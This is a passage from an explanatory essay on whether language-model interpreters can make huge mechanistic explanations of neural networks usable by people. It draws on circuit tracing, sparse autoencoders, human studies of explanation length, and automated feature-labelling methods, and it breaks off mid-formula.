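# Can AI interpreters make explanations of neural networks usable when they are too long for a person?

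## What explanation length means and what an AI interpreter might change

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights automatically, so no programmer writes down the rules the network follows, and researchers have to recover them afterwards. For a large network, the resulting explanation can have millions of parts.

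Suppose such an account is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produces the network's output, and contains a million separate statements. No person will work through it, but a language model can process all of it and write a report. Does that make the explanation usable by a person?

The subject model is the network under study. An interpreter is an AI model that writes, summarizes or checks an explanation of it. Explanation length is the number of separate statements a person would have to take in to use the whole explanation.

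### The Dallas example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) works through a case small enough to follow from start to finish. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might compute the same two steps, or it might have memorized the association from a similar sentence in training. The output would be the same either way, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to find out which it did.

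Researchers could look directly at neurons and activations. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number from the numbers it receives, and activations are the numbers that a network computes at one point while it processes an input. Usually no single neuron stands for a concept such as Texas. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. On this hypothesis, the readable unit is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a feature.

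To find features, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and b is a constant offset. Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ. The penalty pushes most of them to zero, so any single input involves only a few features. But the full set of features is large. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, which are easier to read than the neurons but up to 256 times as many.

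To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It has 30 million features and predicts the output of the network's neuron layers. To label a feature, they read passages of text on which it was active and wrote a short description. On the Dallas sentence, some active features related to Dallas, some to Texas and some to capitals, while others raised the probability of "Austin" as the next word.

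The next task was to find the circuit, the set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour. Researchers do this with an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly active features and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, reports that even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The method therefore prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. For the Dallas example, the researchers sorted related features by hand into groups ("supernodes") and drew a diagram with a handful of boxes. In it, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads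 to "say Austin". The shortcut also exists, as a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

All this describes the substitute network built from features, and is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To test it, researchers change one of the model's internal states and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. It is much weaker evidence that the diagram is complete. The example is also one of the method's successes, and the method gave the researchers satisfying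 insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, and their work is hosted on Neuronpedia, an online platform for inspecting features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the city-to-state-to-capital case in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using plain neurons instead of learned features. Small sets of neurons carried the individual steps, and steering them changed the output, so the claim that neurons are unreadable needs some qualification.

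Arora and colleagues also use a numerical measure of faithfulness. They keep the circuit C, set everything outside it to its average activation, and compute

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is a score for the behaviour, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. For agreement between subject and verb, where m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct verb form, about 200 neurons came close to 1. That is a tiny part of the network. It is also 200 items to read about a rule that schoolbooks put in one sentence, and the score is the same whether or not anyone can say what the 200 neurons do.

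The length of an explanation depends on its level of detail. The Dallas explanation can be one sentence with two steps, a diagram of a few boxes, a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes, or an unpruned graph whose edges may number in the millions. All of these draw on a list of 30 million features. Each shorter version leaves something out. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and that there is almost always more to a mechanism than the story they tell about it.

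### Why short explanations were prized

Older work in the field mostly avoided the problem by keeping models small. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called the ideal behind this practice simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, the person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. An explanation passes the same test if a person can use it and the input to work out the output in reasonable time.

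This ideal gave a reason to prefer models with few terms. Lipton's example is the lasso, which fits linear models with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that makes many of them exactly zero. The sparse autoencoder applies the same kind of penalty, but to the features active at one moment, so the full list of features stays as long as before. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still favors short models. It limits the depth of decision trees, includes a method that finds provably minimal trees, and searches for short formulas, and it justifies all three by the reader's cognitive load. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring interpretability, and scored people on multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output.

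Lipton did not think that any family of models was inherently readable. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that people's answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observed that a decision tree has two sizes, the total number of nodes and the length of the path that a single prediction takes. A balanced tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on each path has about a million endpoints, yet a person can check any one prediction by reading twenty lines. Whether a person can use an explanation of a million statements therefore depends largely on whether each of their questions involves only a few statements and whether they can find those few. The path is obvious in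 a decision tree, but finding the relevant statements is most of the work in explaining a neural network.

One way to get shorter explanations is to make the network simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and found small circuits containing recognisable concepts. Sparser weights make a model less capable, although this tradeoff is less severe in larger models.

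The alternative is to keep the long explanation and help the reader use it, but the older definitions are an obstacle. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires that a person understand every part of a transparent model without additional tools. A language model used as an interpreter is an additional tool, so an explanation that people can use only through one fails this standard, however good the language model is. People already rely on instruments and other experts, and they could reasonably rely on an interpreter too if they had a reason to. That reason has to depend on what the interpreter does for them.

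### Summary, retrieval and delegation

An interpreter can shorten the explanation. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the step that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. On the Dallas sentence, with the small open model Gemma-2-2B as subject model, a language model described each of 42 features and then sorted the descriptions into named groups. Annotating a graph of this size costs about five cents, while a full annotation by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The person reads a few group names and has to trust that the names fit and that the summary left out nothing important. On arithmetic prompts, the same pipeline produced labels too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation, which in Claude 3.5 Haiku includes separate paths for the rough size of a sum and for its last digit. Someone who saw only the summary could not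 tell that this detail was missing. Machine-made summaries can also be long. *ADAG* (2026), another automatic method, has groups numbered as high as 60 for the Dallas prompt, with descriptions such as "capital initial letters" and "not[S-initial capitals]".

Retrieval leaves the explanation at full length and fetches the part that bears on a question. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive display for this purpose, in which a researcher follows one path through the graph and calls up the details of a feature when needed. Adding a language model could let people ask questions in ordinary words. They would then read a small number of original statements, which they could examine directly, an advantage over a summary. But they would have to trust the search to find everything relevant. Someone who asks which features connect Dallas to Texas may get a correct answer and never learn of the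 direct path from Dallas to Austin.

In delegation, the interpreter reads the explanation and judges it on the person's behalf. Patel and colleagues tried a mild form of this. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each graph was, and looked at the ten that passed this filter. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, features for rivers and streams were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the sentence had not mentioned water. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of planning. They relied on the ratings to set aside the other 990 graphs without opening them. That hardly matters in a search for curiosities, where missing an example does little harm, but it would matter a great deal if the question were whether any of the thousand graphs showed something dangerous.

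Lipton, writing about trust in predictive models generally, argued that people may need to know which cases a model gets right, as well as how often it is right, to feel comfortable handing over control. If its mistakes fall where people would also go wrong, handing over control creates no expected loss. If it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person involved. This comparison is hard to make for an interpreter that judges explanations too long to read, because there are no human verdicts to compare with.

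### What stops a person from using a long explanation

Long explanations are hard for people to use for at least three reasons, and easing one may not ease the others. The most familiar is that a person can hold only so much in mind, which is the limit Lipton refers to when he writes about contemplating the entire model at once. Experiments with human readers can measure this limit. Grouping helps because a person can hold a diagram with six boxes in mind, but not a graph with 400 nodes.

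Reading time also limits how long an explanation a person can use. At ten seconds per statement, a million statements take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, even for a reader who never has to remember more than one at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Current models write chains of reasoning that are thousands of words long, and the same article names AI assistance as one possible way to extend the analysis to that length.

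The remaining limit is the ability to tell whether a statement is true. A person can have plenty of time and still be unable to verify a single short sentence. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" is adequate on this prompt but may mislead on another, and a reader cannot discover that from the label. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones. Checking labels by machine is also difficult. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that the most common test uses another opaque language model, so a good score may reflect that model's skill at guessing rather than the quality of the label.

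A summary can reduce the demands on a person's memory and time, but it can also make this last problem worse, because the person no longer sees the statements the summary rests on. Interventions help somewhat, because an experiment can test a claim without anyone reading the whole graph. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results. But they also knew what to expect. Anyone can look up the capital of California, so they could recognise "Sacramento" as the answer the intervention should produce, even though it was wrong for the original question. When people do not already understand a behaviour, someone has to work out what the intervention should produce. If the interpreter makes that prediction too, the person needs a way to judge whether it follows from the explanation.

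## How much explanation a person can use

Experiments with human readers have measured two of these limits, memory and reading time. Researchers give people explanations of different sizes, ask questions that require using them, and record how long people take and how often they are right. The explanations are tiny compared with a large network, usually about ten lines or a few dozen concepts, so the results only show how difficulty grows with length for short explanations.

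### What slows readers down

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested people on rules about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants saw the rules for one alien's tastes, some facts about its situation and a recommended meal, and had to decide whether the meal fitted the rules. In one line, a rainy weekend might make the alien sad, and in another, a sad alien might want vegetables and candy, or spices. The reader then has to carry the new concept "sad" from one line to the other. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, the length of each rule's conclusion, and how often the same condition recurred.

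This task is called verification. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) kept the aliens and added two tasks. In simulation, people worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In counterfactual reasoning, one fact about the alien changed and people had to say whether that changed the verdict on the recommendation. Narayanan's team recruited 600 people and analysed data from 452, while Lage's team recruited 900 and analysed data from 367. Both dropped people who failed the practice questions, many of whom were apparently rushing through for the payment. The results therefore describe readers who had shown they could do the task.

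New concepts added the most time, between five and eight seconds each in the earlier experiments and about six in the later ones. An extra line added three to four seconds in the earlier experiments but about one in the later ones, where the effect was statistically significant in one of the two alien scenarios. Repeating a condition added about two seconds when Lage and colleagues first tested it, but had no significant effect when they tested it again.

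People answered roughly 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions wherever it occurred than when the combination had its own name. Both teams had expected the names to save time. Names may slow readers down because they have to consult two lines, the definition and the rule that uses it, instead of one long line.

Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy declined slightly as explanations grew longer, and Lage's team found no significant effect from any kind of complexity. But participants had no time limit and were told to put accuracy first, so they could spend longer on harder explanations. When Lage's team pressed people for time in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply.

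Counterfactual questions also took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a user study of systems that make recommendations to groups, reports a similar gap. Participants needed about 113 seconds for a counterfactual question and 48 to 59 for a simulation question, and the type of explanation made little difference to the time. Counterfactual questions may take longer because the reader has to run through the model more than once. Predicting the effect of an intervention on a neural network means answering the same kind of question.

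### The ceiling of 32 concepts

Some methods explain an image classifier's output as a weighted sum of named concepts. For example, they might explain the label "bedroom" by the presence of a bed, a lamp and 35 other things. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the methods of the time used lists of 112, 660 or even 1,197 concepts, and asked how many a person could handle.

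The study's 125 participants looked at photographs and marked which concepts on a list were present. The interface used these marks to calculate a score for each of four types of scene, and participants then guessed which type the classifier had chosen.

| Concepts on the list | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct prediction of the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
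| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each image but less on each concept, and they missed more of the concepts that were present. Their ability to predict the output hardly changed. A comparison group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each type of scene, and still predicted the output correctly 60% of the time, taking 11.6 seconds per image.

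The ceiling of 32 concepts rests largely on a second part of the study, in which participants chose their preferred tradeoff between a short explanation and one that accounted for more of the classifier's outputs. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test how well anyone performed with more than 32, so the ceiling is a reasonable guide to how long an explanation people will accept, but weaker evidence of the length at which they can no longer use one. The participants also had little background in machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

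Other researchers have nevertheless adopted it as a design rule. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a strict upper bound and reports that most of its explanations use eight concepts or fewer. *ConSim* (2025) starts from as many as 500 concepts but shows only those whose importance exceeds a threshold, even though its readers are language models standing in for people. Such a threshold can exclude many concepts that matter together but are each too weak to pass it.

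### Short explanations and missed errors

An explanation can be well below any such limit and still fail to help people notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

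People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at working out what it would predict, so a short explanation was enough for the simulatability that Lipton described. But they were no better at following the model when it was right. The test also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced much too high. Participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct these prices than those who could not.

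Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights distracted participants from the apartments. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a short note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. An AI interpreter could write notes like this, which would take almost no time to read. But it would first have to recognise which cases are unusual, and a reader who depends on the notes will probably overlook any unusual case without one.

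Similar problems arise with explanations in ordinary prose, the form in which an interpreter would usually report. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), others with a short one or with only a phrase about how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase.

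There is some evidence that medium-length explanations work best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to 15 reasoning questions. When the model was wrong, participants had an estimated 54% chance of noticing if the answer was medium-length, compared with 25% for short answers and 31% for long ones. All the answers were between 42 and 150 words. The margins of error overlap because there were so few participants. Each question also had only one answer, at one length, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot because of the questions rather than the length.

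A much larger collection of real conversations does not point to any best length. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health, counting repeated requests and requests for clarification as signs of difficulty. Neither was consistently related to answer length. When short answers used a more varied vocabulary, users repeated themselves less, but this association weakened as answers grew longer. This is weak evidence about comprehension, because the data are observational and people repeat themselves for many reasons. It does fit the paper's starting theory of cognitive load, in which a text's difficulty depends on how many elements a reader must consider together, as well as how many it contains.

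### Chunks, and what a new one costs

Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues call their newly defined concepts "cognitive chunks", a term from research on memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. An item can be a chunk that contains a lot of information. In Lage and colleagues' example, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA.

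The limit on memory therefore applies to chunks, and each chunk can stand for very many raw statements. This is the best reason to hope that an interpreter could make a million statements usable. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support. In the experiment, 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told the rule. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

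How well people predicted an algorithm depended less on the complexity of its computation than on whether they already had a concept that matched it. They predicted well when the algorithm followed a single concept that they already knew and applied it much as they would. This held even for algorithms built on large language models. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted words.

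However, a person can predict an output without knowing how the network produces it. Knowing the state capitals is enough to predict "Austin" in the Dallas example.

Familiar chunks also take little time to use because the reader learned them long ago. The alien experiments suggest that an unfamiliar one adds about six seconds, but this is close to a best case. The definition was one line long, combined ordinary words and stayed on the screen. It also applied to a single alien, so participants could not learn a concept once and reuse it over many questions. If learning a term takes c seconds and each later use saves s seconds, the reader recovers the learning time after c/s uses. A researcher who spends months on one network might use hundreds of new terms that often, but someone who wants an answer to one question may be better off with a longer explanation without them.

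The choice of words in a machine-made summary therefore matters as much as the number of groups. A reader can understand a group of features called "Texas" with almost no effort. The group that *ADAG* described as "not[S-initial capitals]" is a new concept, and the reader has to work out what belongs in it. A familiar word would save that effort, but if the features match its ordinary meaning only roughly, the reader will apply that meaning anyway and make wrong predictions. An interpreter instructed to be brief and clear may well choose such ill-fitting words often, because familiar words read best.

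### Reading 34 million features

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. The largest had 34 million features. Suppose a person spends one minute on each:

34,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 567,000 hours

567,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours per working year ≈ 283 working years

At six seconds per feature, the time a new concept took in the alien experiments, going through the list would still take 28 years. Both figures leave out the connections between features.

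Reading time is an easier limit to relax than working memory. A staff of 283 people could finish in a year, and language models can do the same reading for money. But each person would have read only about 120,000 features, or 0.35% of the list. If the features were in random order, two that work together in a circuit would have about a 1 in 283 chance of going to the same reader. Sorting them by topic first would help, but someone would have to know which features belong together. More staff also wouldn't expand the working memory of the person using the result, who would face 283 reports, nearly nine times the ceiling that Ramaswamy's team proposed for concepts.

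Grouping chunks into larger chunks can ease that second limit. If every group contains seven items, nine levels of grouping cover about 40 million (7⁹) features. A person could read seven names, choose one, read the seven names inside it, and continue this way to reach any single feature after reading 63 names. Lipton described a similar short path through a large decision tree.

A tree of features works only if each feature has one natural place in it. The Texas features helped produce "Austin" together with features for "capital", but a tree that separates places from political terms would put the two on different branches. Someone also has to name the groups, about 5.7 million of them for 34 million features, and a person will see only a small fraction of these names. Suppose the reader picks the right branch 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance of making all nine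 choices correctly is then 0.95⁹, or about 63%. A reader who ends up at the wrong feature will have seen 63 clear names along the way and may not know which of them was misleading.

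## How language models label the parts of a network

Before anyone can search or group millions of features, each one needs a label that describes what it responds to or does. Lindsey and colleagues wrote their labels by hand, which is manageable for the features of one graph. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to label the features of whole networks, and many current methods are variations on the first such method.

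### Label, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure. The researchers first run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record how active a given neuron is on every token (a word or a piece of a word). GPT-4 then labels the neuron based on the 20 texts that activate it most strongly.

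GPT-4 then reads some of these texts, with the activations alongside the tokens, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that this step uses five excerpts. One label, quoted by the news site The Decoder, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

To test the label, researchers next give GPT-4 the label and some new text, without any activations, and ask it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. They call this simulation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a version in which predictions run from 0 for no activation to 10 for a very strong one. Simulation applies Lipton's simulatability to a single neuron, with a language model in place of the human reader.

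The simulation score is the correlation between the real and the predicted activations:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the real and predicted activations rise and fall exactly together, and a score near 0 means the label does not help predict the real activation. *NeuronScope* (2026), a later system in which several language models produce a label together, still uses this formula.

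To see how the score works, suppose a unit responds to text about law and government in Texas, and the test text is "The Texas court sat in Dallas".

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from the label "Texas" | Predicted from "law and government in Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| court | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| sat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dallas | 4 | 8 | 3 |

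Each column averages 3. For the label "Texas", the products of the deviations from 3 add up to 9 + 35 − 9 + 9 + 9 + 5 = 58. The squared deviations add up to 62 for the real activations and 110 for the predicted ones, so the score is 58/√(62 × 110), or about 0.70. The longer label scores 66/√(62 × 72), or about 0.99. Most of the difference comes from the word "court".

Correlation ignores scale. If someone halved every number in the third column, the score would still be 0.70. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, ablation scoring, which puts the predicted activations into the subject model in place of the real ones:

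ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) measures how far replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. D(average) measures the shift when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Because a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way people could not follow, they also checked that human judges preferred higher-scoring labels.

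An explanation's score also depends on the test texts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and texts on which the neuron was very active.

### The results for GPT-2

OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The researchers said most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the labels with the best scores.

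In a 2023 comparison, human contractors wrote better labels than GPT-4. In 2024, however, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that language models and people gave similar explanations of sparse autoencoder features. The human explanations came from one researcher, who labelled 35 features.

Scores rose somewhat when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them. But scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger subject models, which is discouraging for a method meant to explain large models.

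The neurons themselves may be much of the problem. If one neuron responds to citations, dialogue and Korean text, no short label will predict its activity well. Bills and colleagues looked for units that are easier to label. They started from a random direction in one layer's activations, labelled it, adjusted the direction to raise the label's score, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Some of this gain comes from the procedure itself, which chose the directions for their scores. Sparse autoencoders are also used to find better units, but their training doesn't use labels, so they give a fairer test of whether the features they find are easier to describe than neurons.

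### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sparse autoencoders and confirmed that their features are much easier to describe than neurons. The scale was also much larger. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, would alone require tens of millions of labels.

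Their pipeline collects activations on 10 million tokens of web text and shows a language model 32-token excerpts in which the tokens that activate a feature are marked. A feature can get a label only if it is active somewhere in the sample. In one autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% were never active on these texts, compared with only 1% on a collection closer to the autoencoder's own training data. The share of features that get a label therefore depends partly on which texts researchers choose.

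The choice of excerpts poses a similar problem. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss weaker uses of the feature, while labels based on the whole range cover more cases but can be too vague to be useful. One published label, for third-person feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence, did very well in tests. Another covered nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", a large part of the language, and did little better than guessing on one of the two main tests.

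Those tests replace simulation with yes-or-no questions. Autoencoder features are inactive on most tokens, so Paulo and colleagues reasoned that predicting whether a feature is active covers most of the task, and that predicting its exact strength matters less.

In detection, a language model reads the label and several excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature, without having to identify the word that activates it. One example in the paper is a feature for American football positions, specifically the tight end. The correct answer is yes for a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for a phrase about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

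In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the language model uses the label to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens. In the football example, the feature is active on "tight end" and "running backs" but not on "about", even though "about" occurs in a sentence about football coaches. A label such as "American football" might pass the detection test because the feature is active mostly in texts about football, but fuzzing can reveal that the label is too broad.

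A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case where the feature is active, so its recall is high, but it also covers many where the feature is inactive, so its precision is low. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". Detection can measure both errors because it uses both active and inactive examples.

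Detection and fuzzing, which ask for yes-or-no answers, are also much cheaper than simulation. To test a label on five excerpts, simulation used about 24,000 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, while detection or fuzzing used fewer than 800 of input and 12 of output. At July 2024 prices, simulation was about 38 times as expensive. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, which suggests that the tests measure something related but are not interchangeable.

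*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to 540 features that respond to a single language, such as Turkish or Thai. Median accuracy was 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, where guessing would give 50%. Paulo and colleagues had reported a similar 70 to 80% for features in general. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64, so the labels missed about a third of the cases where a feature was active. A reader who relies on these labels will be right more often than not, but will make many mistakes over a long list.

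### Labels based on a feature's effects

These labels all describe the input, but some features are easier to understand by their effect on the output. EleutherAI describes one that was active on a mix of prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks. The language model found no pattern in them. It was then given a list of the words that the feature makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself", and revised its label accordingly. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature that makes words about reputation more likely but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

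They test such labels by intervening on the feature while the subject model writes:

S = average of log p(label | text written with the intervention) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the label after reading the text. If the intervention makes the subject model write about reputation, the label "words related to reputation" becomes more probable and S is positive.

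Paulo and colleagues report that this score identifies features that input-based tests miss. But when EleutherAI added the words a feature promotes to the evidence for ordinary labels, detection and fuzzing scores did not improve significantly. Those scores only measure how well a label predicts inputs, so they could hardly show whether the labels described outputs better. A fair comparison would score every label on both inputs and outputs, and a complete label might need two parts, one describing when the feature is active and one describing what it does.

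### Agents that test their own labels

One way to check a label is to try it on new examples, and several systems automate this. SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe, has a language model write texts that fit the label and measures how much more active the unit is on them than on unrelated text. Its developers tested it on artificial units built to respond to known descriptions. SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the developers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could draw on. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task easier.

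MAIA, a system for image models, plans a series of experiments. It can generate a picture, edit it, measure a neuron's response and choose the next test. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs, MAIA could remove the dog from a picture and see whether the activation drops. For artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier single-step method and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

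*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a comparable system for language models. InterpAgent starts from an ordinary label, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the subject model. It then ranks competing labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and rewrites them to improve their weakest results.

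The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. After revision, every top label described the feature as responding to informal French instead. For another feature, the system found two descriptions with similar support, one about code and equations and one about medical research, and reported both.

The overall gain is harder to see. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures do not show that a revised label is usually better than the original, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take them as a consistent improvement. Each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. Claude's result is only slightly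 above this, on a sample of 60 features, and Gemini's is slightly below. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for about 37% of features, more often than the label from any single round of revision. Having five labels to choose from may still help if the ranking is reliable.

### Labels from the feature itself

SAGE is another recent agent that proposes, tests and refines labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) include it among the methods that infer a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. They object that these methods describe what the texts have in common, which may not be what the feature represents. Researchers also have to collect the texts again for every new autoencoder, which takes a lot of computation.

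Their alternative uses no example texts once training is complete. SAEVerbalizer takes the feature's direction, which is a list of numbers, and adds it to the activations of a language model while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation:

h′ = h + α n v

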